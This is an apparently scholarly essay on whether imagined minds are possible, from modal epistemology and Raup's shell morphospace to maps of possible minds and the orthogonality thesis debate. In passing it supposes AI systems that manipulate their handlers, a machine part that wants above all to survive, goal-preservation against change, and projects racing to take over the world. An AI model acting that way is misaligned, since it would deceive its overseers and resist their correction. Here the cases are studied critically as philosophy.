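The main reply to van Inwagen is that he requires too much detail. He accepts that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. But as *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* reports, the philosopher Heimir Geirsson objects that we can't imagine that world in full detail either, including whether Jackie Kennedy would still have married Onassis and what the wedding would have been like. If missing detail prevents us from knowing that a purple cow is possible, it should also prevent us from knowing that Kennedy could have died naturally. *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism* defends van Inwagen against an objection along these lines.

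*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* takes the middle position that analogies with familiar cases can entitle us to ignore some details. Fischer and Leon's standard seems to me the most useful here. On their account, a missing detail undermines a claim of possibility when we have reason to think the detail is relevant and no reason to think anyone could fill it in suitably. For example, the electrons are relevant to whether iron could be transparent, but the wedding is irrelevant to whether Kennedy could have had a heart attack.

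In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri instead doubt van Inwagen's assumption that we learn what is possible by imagining whole worlds. They prefer a method from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, which is to suppose that something is the case, work out what else would then be the case, and check for a contradiction. Finding none does not prove that the supposition is possible, but they argue that a thorough search can give us knowledge that it is, just as a long record of failed attempts to refute a theory can be strong evidence that the theory is consistent.

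Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri partly agree with van Inwagen. They conclude that his examples are difficult to know about, but not unknowable. The further a supposition is from the actual world, the fewer known facts we can use to work out its consequences. We can say a lot about a universe that contains only two metal spheres, because we can keep the actual laws of nature. It is much harder to say how things would go under unfamiliar laws.

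The paperclip machine is close to the actual world in one way, since we can imagine it without changing any physics. But most of what we know about intelligent agents comes from humans and other animals, and imagining the machine means supposing that some of this doesn't hold for it. Defenders and critics disagree about which facts of psychology to keep, and we have to decide that before we can work out what the machine would do.

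### Zombies

One imagined combination that philosophers have debated is the *zombie*, which is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. It says "ouch" when it stubs its toe but feels nothing. This recombination keeps every human function and removes one trait, experience.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that zombies are possible because they are conceivable, and that experience must therefore be something beyond the physical facts. In 2002 he used three distinctions to separate several meanings of "conceivable".

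- **Prima facie and ideal.** Something is prima facie conceivable if it passes on first consideration, and ideally conceivable if no better reasoning would overturn that verdict. Before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a counterexample was prima facie conceivable to mathematicians, who could not rule it out. It was never ideally conceivable.
- **Negative and positive.** Something is negatively conceivable if we can't rule it out by reasoning alone. It is positively conceivable if we can imagine a situation that makes it true, and could fill in any further details without contradiction. The Nobel ceremony does not meet the positive standard for transparent iron, because the sheet could be glass.
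- **Primary and secondary.** Something is primarily conceivable if, setting aside what we have learnt from experience, the world could turn out that way. It is secondarily conceivable if things might have been that way, given what the world is actually like. Reasoning alone does not show that water is H₂O, so in the primary sense we can conceive of its being something else. But given that water is H₂O, many philosophers hold that nothing else could have been water.

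Chalmers thinks prima facie conceivability is an imperfect guide to possibility, and that positively conceiving of something is better evidence that it is possible than failing to rule it out. His case rests on *ideal* conceivability, in the primary sense. This standard is demanding, and van Inwagen might well question whether anyone has met it.

Chalmers uses a puzzle that goes back to José Benardete in 1964 to show that recombining conceivable parts can produce a contradiction. In the puzzle, there are infinitely many grim reapers. One will kill you at 1 p.m. if you are still alive, another at 12.30, another at 12.15, and so on, with the times getting ever closer to noon. Nothing else can kill you. Each reaper seems possible, so it seems that we could put them all together. But you can't be alive at any time after noon, because some reaper would have acted before then, and no reaper can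 have killed you, because an earlier one should already have done so.

Many philosophers who think that everything is physical accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. They reply that we have two concepts of a single thing. We can think of pain as a brain state or in terms of how it feels, and these concepts are different enough that we can apply one without the other. But having two concepts does not show there are two things. People once had separate concepts of the morning star and the evening star, and both were Venus. Chalmers uses the primary sense to deal with such cases, and philosophers still dispute whether it works for experience.

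Even if Chalmers is right about zombies, that does not show that anyone could build a paperclip machine. Chalmers finds it very implausible that conceivability entails *physical* possibility. We can conceive of an object moving at a billion metres per second, which is physically impossible because it is more than three times the speed of light. His argument about experience requires only that a zombie be possible in some world, whatever its laws of nature, while an argument about a dangerous machine requires one that our own laws of nature permit.

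### Raup's shells

Biologists have imagined shells that do not exist and can compare them with real ones. The American palaeontologist David Raup generated such shells with an analog computer and displayed them on an oscilloscope. We can think of a shell as a tube left behind by an opening that grows as it travels around an axis. Raup (1966), in *Geometric analysis of shell coiling; general problems*, used a few geometric parameters to describe how coiled shells differ. *Analysis of Heteromorph Ammonoids by Differential Geometry* lists four parameters.

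- W is the expansion rate, the factor by which the shell's radius grows with each full turn, or *whorl*.
- D describes how far the opening is from the axis.
- T describes how quickly the opening moves along the axis as it turns. If T is zero the shell coils flat, and a larger T gives a spire, as in many snails.
- S is the shape of the opening, which might be a circle or an ellipse.

*Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* defines D as the ratio of the shell's inner radius to its outer radius. Suppose that a flat shell has W = 2, so the distance from the axis to its outer edge doubles with each turn, and that this distance is now 8 millimetres. One turn earlier, the outer edge was 4 millimetres from the axis in the same direction. If D = 0.4, the inner edge of the current whorl is at 3.2 millimetres, so it overlaps the previous whorl. If D = 0.6, the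 inner edge is at 4.8 millimetres, which leaves a gap of 0.8 millimetres between the whorls. In general, the whorls touch or overlap when W × D is 1 or less. A designer who has chosen W and D therefore can't adjust overlap as a separate trait.

Each choice of the four numbers is a point in a four-dimensional space of shell forms, called a *morphospace*. *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* quotes Raup's assumption that the parameters are independent and that "all combinations of the four are possible". The assumption behind a recombined mind is very similar, but unstated.

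Okabe and Yoshimura (2017), in *Optimal designs of mollusk shells from bivalves to snails*, credit Raup with observing that the vast majority of theoretically possible shell forms do not occur in nature. According to *Deep questions about the nature of early-life signals*, bivalves such as clams, gastropods such as snails, and cephalopods such as the nautilus cluster in distinct regions of the space.

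Part of the rest is empty because the forms there cannot exist. Raup's numbers describe only a surface, but a real shell also has thick walls and an animal inside. Okabe and Yoshimura added a number for how wall thickness changes as the shell grows. When the thickness grew in proportion to everything else, their model led to "impossibly tight coiling".

In other places a shell could exist but would do badly. Okabe and Yoshimura explain the characteristic shapes of real shells by their efficient use of shell material. *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* instead explains shell shapes by trade-offs, in which a shape that is good for one task is worse for another. A sculptor could still make a wasteful shell, even though an animal with that shell might never survive in the sea.

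A shell shape might also work well but not have evolved yet. Evolution starts from existing animals, and some shapes may be far from any of them. Other shapes evolved in animals that are now extinct. Ammonoids, a group of coiled cephalopods, lived from about 400 to 65 million years ago, so a survey of living species would miss many shells that worked for a long time.

We can't tell from an empty region alone which of these explanations is right. The map can also be wrong. *A universal power law for modelling the growth and form of teeth* found real shells that Raup's model cannot generate, including that of the nautilus, and proposed an extra parameter to accommodate them. Filin (2026), in *Geometry of coiling*, found that a widely used measure of a shell's pointedness is a by-product of other features of its growth, so it adds no information of its own. A map of possible minds could likewise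 omit an important trait or count a single trait twice.

### Four tests for an imagined mind

Together, these arguments suggest four questions to ask about a recombined mind. The philosophers and biologists were not discussing the paperclip machine, so I am the one applying their arguments to it.

*Are the traits distinct?* If a machine keeps its goal in one component and does its planning in another, the two are distinct in the sense that an engineer could change one and leave the other alone. Bostrom's premise of a definite, declarative goal-structure suggests a machine of this kind. If the machine's goals are spread through everything it has learnt, we can't assume that we could replace them and keep its abilities.

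*Is there a mechanism?* We need some account of what would produce each trait and why the traits would not interfere with each other, though not a full blueprint. The mechanism also has to be physically possible. AIXI, for example, has an exact description, but nobody can build it. If nobody can suggest a mechanism, we don't know whether the combination is possible, as with transparent iron.

The easiest test is whether there is a known instance of the combination, and passing it settles the matter. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote Williamson's remark that "actuality is often the best argument for possibility". Deep Blue showed that champion-level chess can exist without conversation. To show that the two are separable, we also need an instance of conversation without champion-level chess, and most people are one. For the paperclip machine we have only partial analogies, such as Aaronson's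 brilliant philosophers who now care mostly about heroin. They are evidence that great learning can accompany a narrow goal, but they are humans who once had other desires, and some of them want to stop using heroin.

If a combination of traits has no known instance, it helps to ask why. Nobody has met a genius that wants only paperclips. Natural selection would explain this well enough, since an animal that ignored food and mates to pursue paperclips would leave few descendants. But a machine does not have to find food or mates, so this explanation gives us little reason to think that an engineer could not build such a genius.

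## Maps of possible minds since 1984

Raup could map shells because each choice of his four numbers produced one shell. Nobody has a formula like that for minds, but philosophers and computer scientists have been mapping possible minds for more than forty years. A few of these maps arrange minds by how they work, but most arrange them by their traits, which makes it easy to point to an empty spot and assume that a mind could exist there.

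### Sloman's space of designs

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from a 1984 essay by the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who invited other researchers to help describe its structure. According to *The Universe of Minds*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and to examine how different designs might explain what the survey found. He suggested treating the designs as virtual machines, which are made of running software, like a spreadsheet program, and can be described without mentioning the circuits underneath. Defining intelligence by human capabilities requires only the survey, but removing a trait also requires the explanations.

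Sloman did not want to start by dividing the universe into things that have minds and things that don't. His later paper *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010) shows the problem with making a similar division for the related question of what is conscious. A sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and walks downstairs must have seen the clothes, the door handle and the stairs, and most of us would say that anyone who sees things is conscious. But a sleepwalker is asleep, and most of us would also say that sleeping people are unconscious. If our concept gives both answers about a human being, it won't help us classify all possible animals and machines. Sloman recommends replacing the one question with many about particular capabilities and the designs that produce them.

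Sloman also rejected the idea that having a mind is a matter of degree, like being tall, because he thought the space contained many discontinuities. At a discontinuity, a design gains something that it could not have got from slightly more of what it already had. In his account of introspection, for example, even a simple program introspects in a weak sense when it checks whether two of its stored values are the same, but it does not keep the result. To notice that it is stuck on a problem, a system has to summarize its own activity, for example as "no closer than before", and keep the summaries long enough to compare them. Sloman argued that this requires a part of the system that observes other parts while they are running. Without such a part, a program could not notice that it was stuck, however fast it compared stored values.

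A map of designs can also explain why some traits go together. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, imagines someone who believes there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. A neighbour can understand this without sharing his belief or goal, but she has to represent them in a form that stops them from working as her own, which Sloman calls "encapsulated". He adds that the same or a similar mechanism would be useful for telling stories, planning, and working out what would have happened in other circumstances.

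The paperclip machine could use encapsulation to work out what its handlers want without wanting it too. This at least outlines how it could persuade people without having human desires. Suppose an engineer tried to make the machine less manipulative by removing its understanding of other people's goals. This would also make it worse at planning if the same mechanism handled imagined futures, but not if a separate, similar mechanism did. A list with "understands people" and "makes plans" as separate items doesn't distinguish between these designs.

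In the 1990s, Sloman paired the space of designs with a *niche space*, which contains the sets of requirements a design might have to meet. He expected to find no single right architecture, and many discontinuities in both spaces. He wanted to compare designs as a useful consumer report does, by describing their strengths and weaknesses in various conditions, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure Υ gives each agent a single number.

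Niches make it easier to ask what a trait is for. Sloman describes an "alarm" mechanism that monitors what is going on and, in an emergency, interrupts current activity to make an animal freeze, flee or fight. It has to be fast, so it may rely on crude pattern matching and sometimes go off needlessly. An animal with predators may still be better off with it, while a program in a world where nothing moves may not need it. Sloman treats several emotional states as patterns of activity that alarms produce. "A mind without emotion" could therefore be a mind with no alarms, or one whose alarms are nearly always overruled by a higher level of control. These two designs would probably fail in different ways.

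This approach is slow. In 2010 Sloman wrote that researchers still lacked good concepts for describing designs and requirements, and often used the same word in different senses. Yampolskiy condenses the 1984 essay into fifteen entries, most of them contrasts such as serial or parallel, moving or stationary, and self-aware or not self-aware. The list is easier to use than Sloman's programme, but it leaves out how the entries are related. For example, a serial mind may still be able to be self-aware. Self-observation needs processes that run side by side, but Sloman points out that a computer with only one processor can support them, because they can share the processor while most of the state of each one stays in memory.

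### Counting combinations

Other maps place minds by trait from the start. Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proposed giving every conceivable ability its own axis, including abilities that a system simply has or lacks. Every intelligence then has exactly one point in the space. It does not follow that every point has an intelligence. (Every book in a library has a shelf mark, but plenty of possible shelf marks have no book.)

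Yampolskiy also reproduces a list of minds that the writer Kevin Kelly published in 2007. It includes "General intelligence without self-awareness", "Self-awareness without general intelligence" and "Super logic machine without emotion". If the first two are possible, general intelligence and self-awareness can exist separately, but the list gives no mechanism or known example for either. The list also includes a vast mind that communicates faster than light, which known physics rules out, so a mind's inclusion is not evidence that it could exist.

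The number of combinations isn't much evidence either. If we describe minds by ten traits, each of which a mind either has or lacks, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations.

Now suppose that the ten traits form five pairs, and that in each pair one trait requires the other. For example, a mind might have to keep a record of its progress to notice that it is stuck. It could then have both traits, neither, or only the record-keeping. Each pair allows three combinations instead of four, so five pairs allow 3⁵, or 243. That is less than a quarter of the 1,024 combinations that the same ten traits would allow if they were independent.

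Other dependencies between the same ten traits would give other totals.

| How the traits depend on each other | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| No trait requires another | 1,024 |
| Five pairs, in which one trait requires the other | 243 |
| Five pairs, in which each trait requires the other | 32 |
| A chain, in which each trait after the first requires the one before it | 11 |

We therefore learn little about how many minds are possible by counting combinations until we know the dependencies. These can vary with the architecture, as they did with long division and the slide rule. The 243 combinations are consistent with the five dependencies tested, but some may be impossible for other reasons.

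With a longer list, an enormous number of combinations can remain even after nearly all have been ruled out. A hundred traits give about 10³⁰ combinations. If the traits form fifty pairs of the same kind, about 7 × 10²³ combinations remain, which is less than one in a million. So there could be astronomically many possible minds even if almost any combination you name is impossible.

### Infinitely many minds

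Yampolskiy goes further and argues that there are infinitely many possible minds. He treats a mind as a program, which can be written as a string of binary digits and therefore as a whole number. You could copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change the copy's favourite number to N + 1. You could repeat this forever, and each copy would count as a new mind because it differs from the others in what it knows.

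The argument may be sound, but it does not establish much variety. Applied to a simulated person, which Yampolskiy thinks possible, it produces infinitely many simulated people who differ only in their favourite number. Yampolskiy still expects the study of this space to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge. If there are infinitely many humanlike minds and infinitely many others, "most" has no clear meaning until someone decides how to weight them, just as Legg and Hutter had to weight their environments. Yampolskiy leaves the distribution of minds to future research. The danger also depends on which minds engineers build, and they don't choose designs at random.

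Yampolskiy describes a simple way to generate every mind, which is to go through the whole numbers in order, check whether each one encodes a mind, and keep those that do. But Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no general procedure can decide questions of this kind about what programs do. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the check, though that could miss any mind that takes longer to recognise. As with combinations of traits, listing the candidates is easy, but doing so doesn't identify which of them are minds.

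### Yudkowsky's tiny dot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses a map of minds mainly as a warning. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, all humans fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which may be much smarter than us but are still people in some sense. Around that is a larger region of "posthuman" minds that transhumans might grow into, and the rest of the sphere contains minds stranger still. The whole map floats in a larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection. Natural selection designs complicated things without being a mind. (Bostrom's 2012 paper uses a similar picture to introduce its argument about goals.)

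The dot is tiny because humans share a brain architecture, and a species that reproduces sexually can't vary too much. AIs don't form a natural class in this way. Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which share some cellular machinery. He thinks people who ask what "AIs" will do usually answer by imagining what they themselves would do in the machine's place.

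He supports the warning by counting the minds whose makeup we could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that every such mind does something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true. He concludes that this space contains a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property" that we care to imagine.

The count is weaker than it looks, because two to the trillionth power is the number of strings of a trillion bits, and most of those strings probably describe no mind at all. The chances for a generalisation to fail are also not independent. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If minds are programs, this generalisation is true of all of them, however many there are, because one proof covers every case.

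Yudkowsky allows for such cases by restricting his conclusion to logically consistent properties. But we can then use the conclusion only if we know that a property is consistent, and a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Some consistent properties also cannot be realised. Yudkowsky's position is closer to Sloman's than to Kelly's. He says we should discuss what a mind does as a causal result of what it is made of, because another mind may do it differently.

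### Shanahan's two axes

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, took up Sloman's phrase in a 2016 essay. The map in the essay's opening, which RealClearBooks reprinted as *Conscious exotica* (2020), includes creatures that could have evolved on Earth but didn't, or that could have evolved elsewhere, even if we are alone in the Universe. Shanahan compared minds by how humanlike their behaviour is on one axis and their capacity for consciousness on the other.

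Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, redraws the map with axes for human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, and places a brick where both are lowest. He calls the empty region of high capacity for consciousness and very low human-likeness the "void of inscrutability".

The void is empty for a different reason than the gaps in Raup's space of shells. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, defines an entity's capacity for consciousness as the extent to which words such as "awareness", "feeling" and "attention" apply to it. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that these words get their meaning from the bodies, brains and behaviour that people can observe together. So before asking whether something strange is conscious, we need to be able to "engineer an encounter" with it, that is, to arrange to interact with it in a shared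 world.

Doing this with an octopus takes a wetsuit and scuba gear. A harder case is a featureless white cube that astronauts bring back from the Moon. Suppose scientists discover that its heat patterns are a computation, that the computation simulates a world, and that something in this world behaves like an agent. Engineers then find a way to put an object into the simulation and control it. They still don't know whether the agent is conscious, but they can now begin to find out, as divers did with octopuses. If the cube's behaviour stayed completely unintelligible, Shanahan would say that the language of consciousness didn't apply to it. He would place it next to the brick on his map, however complex it was.

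The two axes are therefore not independent. Shanahan defines capacity for consciousness in a way that prevents a mind with almost no human-likeness from having a high capacity for it. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this approach and holds that whether something is conscious is a fact that social or linguistic consensus does not determine. If Seth is right, the void could contain conscious beings that we have no way of recognising. The two philosophies map the same entities differently, and discovering more entities might not settle which map is right.

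In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) also uses the space of minds to recombine human traits. He suggests breaking consciousness down into aspects that tend to occur together in humans but might occur separately in a machine. He says we can imagine building an AI that is conscious of its surroundings but has no emotions and can't suffer, though he introduces this with "maybe". On Sloman's approach, the next step would be to ask what produces awareness in the machine, and whether it would work without whatever produces emotions.

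Language models have made the human-likeness axis harder to use. Their writing and conversation are very humanlike, but Shanahan calls the way they work underneath "radically exotic". People learn language by interacting with other people in a shared world, while a language model learns it by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection. He also argues that at each point in a conversation, a model could continue as any of several characters that fit what has come before, rather than playing one fixed character.

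Time also affects a model differently than it affects a person. A model produces its reply in separate steps, and Shanahan notes that we could pause it for any length of time between two steps without changing the result. Pausing a cook would change the meal, because the food would keep cooking.

For these reasons he places language-model agents at the very edge of the void. He thinks that bees, octopuses and cats are less exotic than they are, since those animals share our biological heritage and have bodies in our world. If the axis measured only conversation, the agents would be near the human end. A single number for human-likeness has to combine how something talks with what it is and how it lives, and language models show that these can come apart. (His placement covers only simple chat agents of the kind that existed in early 2024, without tools or memory between conversations, and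 many current agents have both.)

Shanahan calls the diagram "obviously philosophically problematic" and says its purpose is "purely rhetorical". He uses it to make a certain way of thinking about difficult cases seem legitimate, not as evidence that a mind exists at any particular point.

### Correcting a habit

A map can be useful even if many of its positions are impossible. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that we should stop measuring all other minds against the human one. He looks for minds in animals, plants, bacteria and machines, and warns that a narrower view makes us more likely to anthropomorphise AI.

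The maps still partly describe minds by comparison with humans. Shanahan's has an axis for human-likeness, and Yudkowsky's regions are transhuman and posthuman. J. Storrs Hall's scheme, which Yampolskiy reproduces, sorts developing AIs into kinds from "hypohuman" to "hyperhuman". It includes "allohuman" for minds that are as capable as humans but in different areas, so this kind is also defined by human capability.

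Still, one counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that every mind resembles ours, and octopuses provide a real one. They differ greatly from us in their bodies, nervous systems and habitat. As Shanahan recounts, a report that preceded a 2022 British animal welfare law found with high confidence that they met seven of its eight criteria for sentience.

In the example with ten traits, suppose you had met only one of the 243 possible kinds of mind and assumed the rest were like it. You would be badly wrong, and ruling out the other 781 combinations as impossible would hardly change that. But the paperclip machine is one particular combination, and someone who knew that 243 of the 1,024 were possible would still have to find out whether it was one of them.

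## The claim that any intelligence can have any goal, 2012 to 2017

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly every pairing of an intelligence with a final goal is possible, including the paperclip machine. He defended it in only a few pages, and much of the later debate has been about how much he established in them.

### From Arendt and Hill to grains of sand

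Bostrom starts with a space of possible minds much like Yudkowsky's, in which all human minds form one small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical, and someone who saw both might not be able to tell them apart.

Bostrom then warns against projecting human motives onto other things. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, and he quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the artist probably never asked whether a giant bug would find her attractive. An alien might well care about food, injury or its offspring because it would have evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these. Bostrom writes that "one can easily conceive" of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate the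 decimals of pi for ever, or to maximise paperclips.

Next he narrows "intelligence" to instrumental intelligence. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so he treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point represents a logically possible agent. *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that we could instead define intelligence to include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing.

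Bostrom concedes some limits:

- A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a very complex goal.
- A system may only "have" a goal if the goal is connected to the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. (Taping a note that reads "cure malaria" inside a thermostat does not give the thermostat that goal.)
- A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

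*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, responds to the first limit by asking why, if some goals are incompatible with low intelligence, others couldn't be incompatible with high intelligence. The wish to be stupid, for example, is incompatible with high intelligence.

As Bostrom's footnote about ease of construction makes clear, the thesis is also only about which pairings are logically possible, or coherent.

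### If beliefs can motivate

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that believing them would move it to act morally. Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. If he was right, the objection fails. But philosophers dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could hold without it.

The agent's desires might be strong enough to override any motivation from its beliefs. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* questions this, because moral beliefs that motivate at all would presumably motivate very strongly. But many people who believe they ought to visit a lonely relative stay at home anyway.

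Another reply is that the agent might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring these beliefs. The 2012 post called this odd, because accurate beliefs seem to be part of being good at planning. A later post on the same blog, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), treated the reply as harder to defeat, because a planner may need true beliefs in some domains but not others. With something like Sloman's encapsulation, the paperclip machine could know what people believe about morality without sharing their beliefs.

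Bostrom finally suggests that the agent might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. He says this would help if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. The 2012 post points out that this condition does little more than restate the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom also discusses an imaginary man described by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain next Wednesday, even though he minds the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

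Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) uses Sharon Street's version of the example to question that reply. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Hortense seems more like someone who changes her final goals twice a week than someone with one odd goal. But a machine whose goal is to make paperclips every day has no such conflict, so the example doesn't count against it.

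### What else supports the thesis?

*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* argues that Bostrom answers objections to his main premise, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, but never formally defends it. Being able to conceive of a sand-counter easily is poor evidence for the premise, for the reason Fischer and Leon gave.

His remark about search is better evidence, because it suggests a mechanism that keeps goals separate from planning. A satnav uses the same procedure to find the way to a hospital or a casino, and the driver chooses the destination.

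Arbital develops this idea by pointing out that researchers can write exact formulas for agents that pursue any goal they are given, provided the agents have unlimited computing power. By early 2017 researchers had described agents that could reason about themselves and keep their goals, but the computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements the agents reasoned about. The doubly exponential function 2^(2^n), for example, is 16 when n is 2, 65,536 when n is 4, and about 18 quintillion when n is 6. The formulas are good evidence that these agents are coherent, but much weaker evidence that an efficient version can be built.

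Even an exact design may not work with every goal. AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can optimize only direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to give it the goal of creating large diamonds in the outside world. This doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only that each goal have at least one suitable design.

Arbital also argues for the thesis without a formula. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for a plan that produced many. In the *weak form* of the thesis, the inference is that some possible agent does the same thinking without being paid, because it wants paperclips. The *strong form* adds that this agent need not be twisted or inefficient, or have a blind spot that stops it from noticing how pointless paperclips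 are.

The aliens' offer shows that someone can be very good at making paperclips without valuing them, but not that a mind would be as capable if it valued only paperclips. The people who took the money would still have curiosity, pride and friends, which might help them think well.

Arbital acknowledges that the weakest argument on its list, Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible minds, supports at most an "ultraweak" form of the thesis. The same reasoning would imply that some possible minds believe 2 + 2 = 5, and we might still expect those minds to be weak or defective.

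In the comments on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky that 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was much too high. Christiano saw only one robust argument for it, which concerned agents with unlimited computing power and so didn't address efficiency. Complex goals might always make a real agent less efficient, though the difference could be small. In Christiano's toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent disadvantage still wins about 48 per cent of the time. Christiano added that if some goals turn out to be incompatible with high intelligence, human values are more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips.

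### Armstrong's defence

Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but first admits that it, "taken literally, is false". Some goals undermine themselves. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. Another agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of its own smarter self, which is roughly a true statement that the smarter self could never prove. That agent could not reach its goal if it became smarter. Other goals are too unwieldy, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

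Armstrong sets these cases aside and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He doesn't need a separate argument for less intelligent agents, because an agent can always be made stupider.

Armstrong's theoretical argument begins with an imaginary super-agent that has AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G. It designs the most effective agent for G that could exist in our universe, and Armstrong takes this to be the intelligent agent he is looking for. That seems to assume the conclusion, because a critic could reply that for some goals even the best possible design isn't very intelligent, or that it is an intelligent machine that has a different goal and pursues G because it is rewarded for doing so.

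Armstrong also lists what anyone who denies the thesis must accept. For some goal G, no evolutionary pressure and no training by reward could produce an efficient agent with that goal, and a human society with huge resources would still fail to design one after a million years. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong, but acknowledges that they all follow from the claim that no such agent can exist. The list therefore adds no independent evidence for the thesis. Similarly, anyone who denies that perpetual-motion machines are possible must accept that a million years of effort would not produce one.

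Armstrong's arguments about AIs that people might build are better because they describe mechanisms. He defines a human-level AI as one that does any task, including debating the proper role of religion in politics, at least as well as an average person. He thinks that if we could build one, we could probably give it any goal that some human has had, including the goals of religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists.

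To go beyond human goals, he proposes building the equivalent of a gunman into the machine. People with a gun to their heads will do almost anything, and the gun does not make them less intelligent. So one part of the machine would be highly intelligent and want above all to survive. The other part, which could be quite simple, would count paperclips and threaten to erase the rest of the machine if the count stopped rising.

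Armstrong informally defines an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this definition, the machine in the gunman design has the goal of making paperclips, but the part of it that thinks wants to survive and makes paperclips as a means. This distinction hardly matters if we are worried about what the machine will do, but it matters to someone who doubts that a mind capable of reflection could care about paperclips alone, because the design contains no such mind.

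For superhuman AIs, Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis. *Incompleteness* is the view that no superintelligence we design could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* is the stronger view that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. He thinks Convergence is very unlikely, because it would have to happen even if the designers foresaw it and tried to prevent it. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He finds Incompleteness more plausible.

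His best argument against both views involves an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. We could connect one to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The human-level AI would ask which action leads to the most paperclips and then take it, and the combined system would be a superintelligence with that goal. Every superintelligence has to predict consequences anyway, so a critic must explain why this skill could serve only certain goals. Human experts routinely advise clients whose goals they don't share. The argument assumes that engineers could build an Oracle that gives honest answers to whoever asks.

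Armstrong concludes that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals extremely little. This is more modest than the thesis itself, which he doesn't claim to have "proved" for agents we could build. For designers, he says, the conclusion is mainly a warning that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

### Goertzel asks what is likely

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran an institute that studied the safety of advanced AI, and Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build advanced AI, disagree about whether Bostrom's thesis matters. Goertzel grants that the thesis may be true, but asks, "who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposes an *Interdependency Thesis*, that intelligence and final goals are "in practice highly and subtly interdependent". He expects that, in the actual world, the probability of having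 any given goal is very different at different levels of intelligence.

Calculating pi, for instance, doesn't need a superintelligence. Goertzel thinks that if we gave a superintelligence this goal and connected it to the real world, it would very likely end up with a less idiotic one. Muehlhauser replies that he doesn't see why it would judge its goal stupid and change it, since it would have a reason to preserve the goal. A reader commented that pi was a bad example anyway, because some people happily spend their lives on it. (They presumably also care about lunch.)

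In *Superintelligence*, an essay about Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) compares the thesis to a result in classical thermodynamics. He says that your head could in principle reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, but that nobody spends much time worrying about this.

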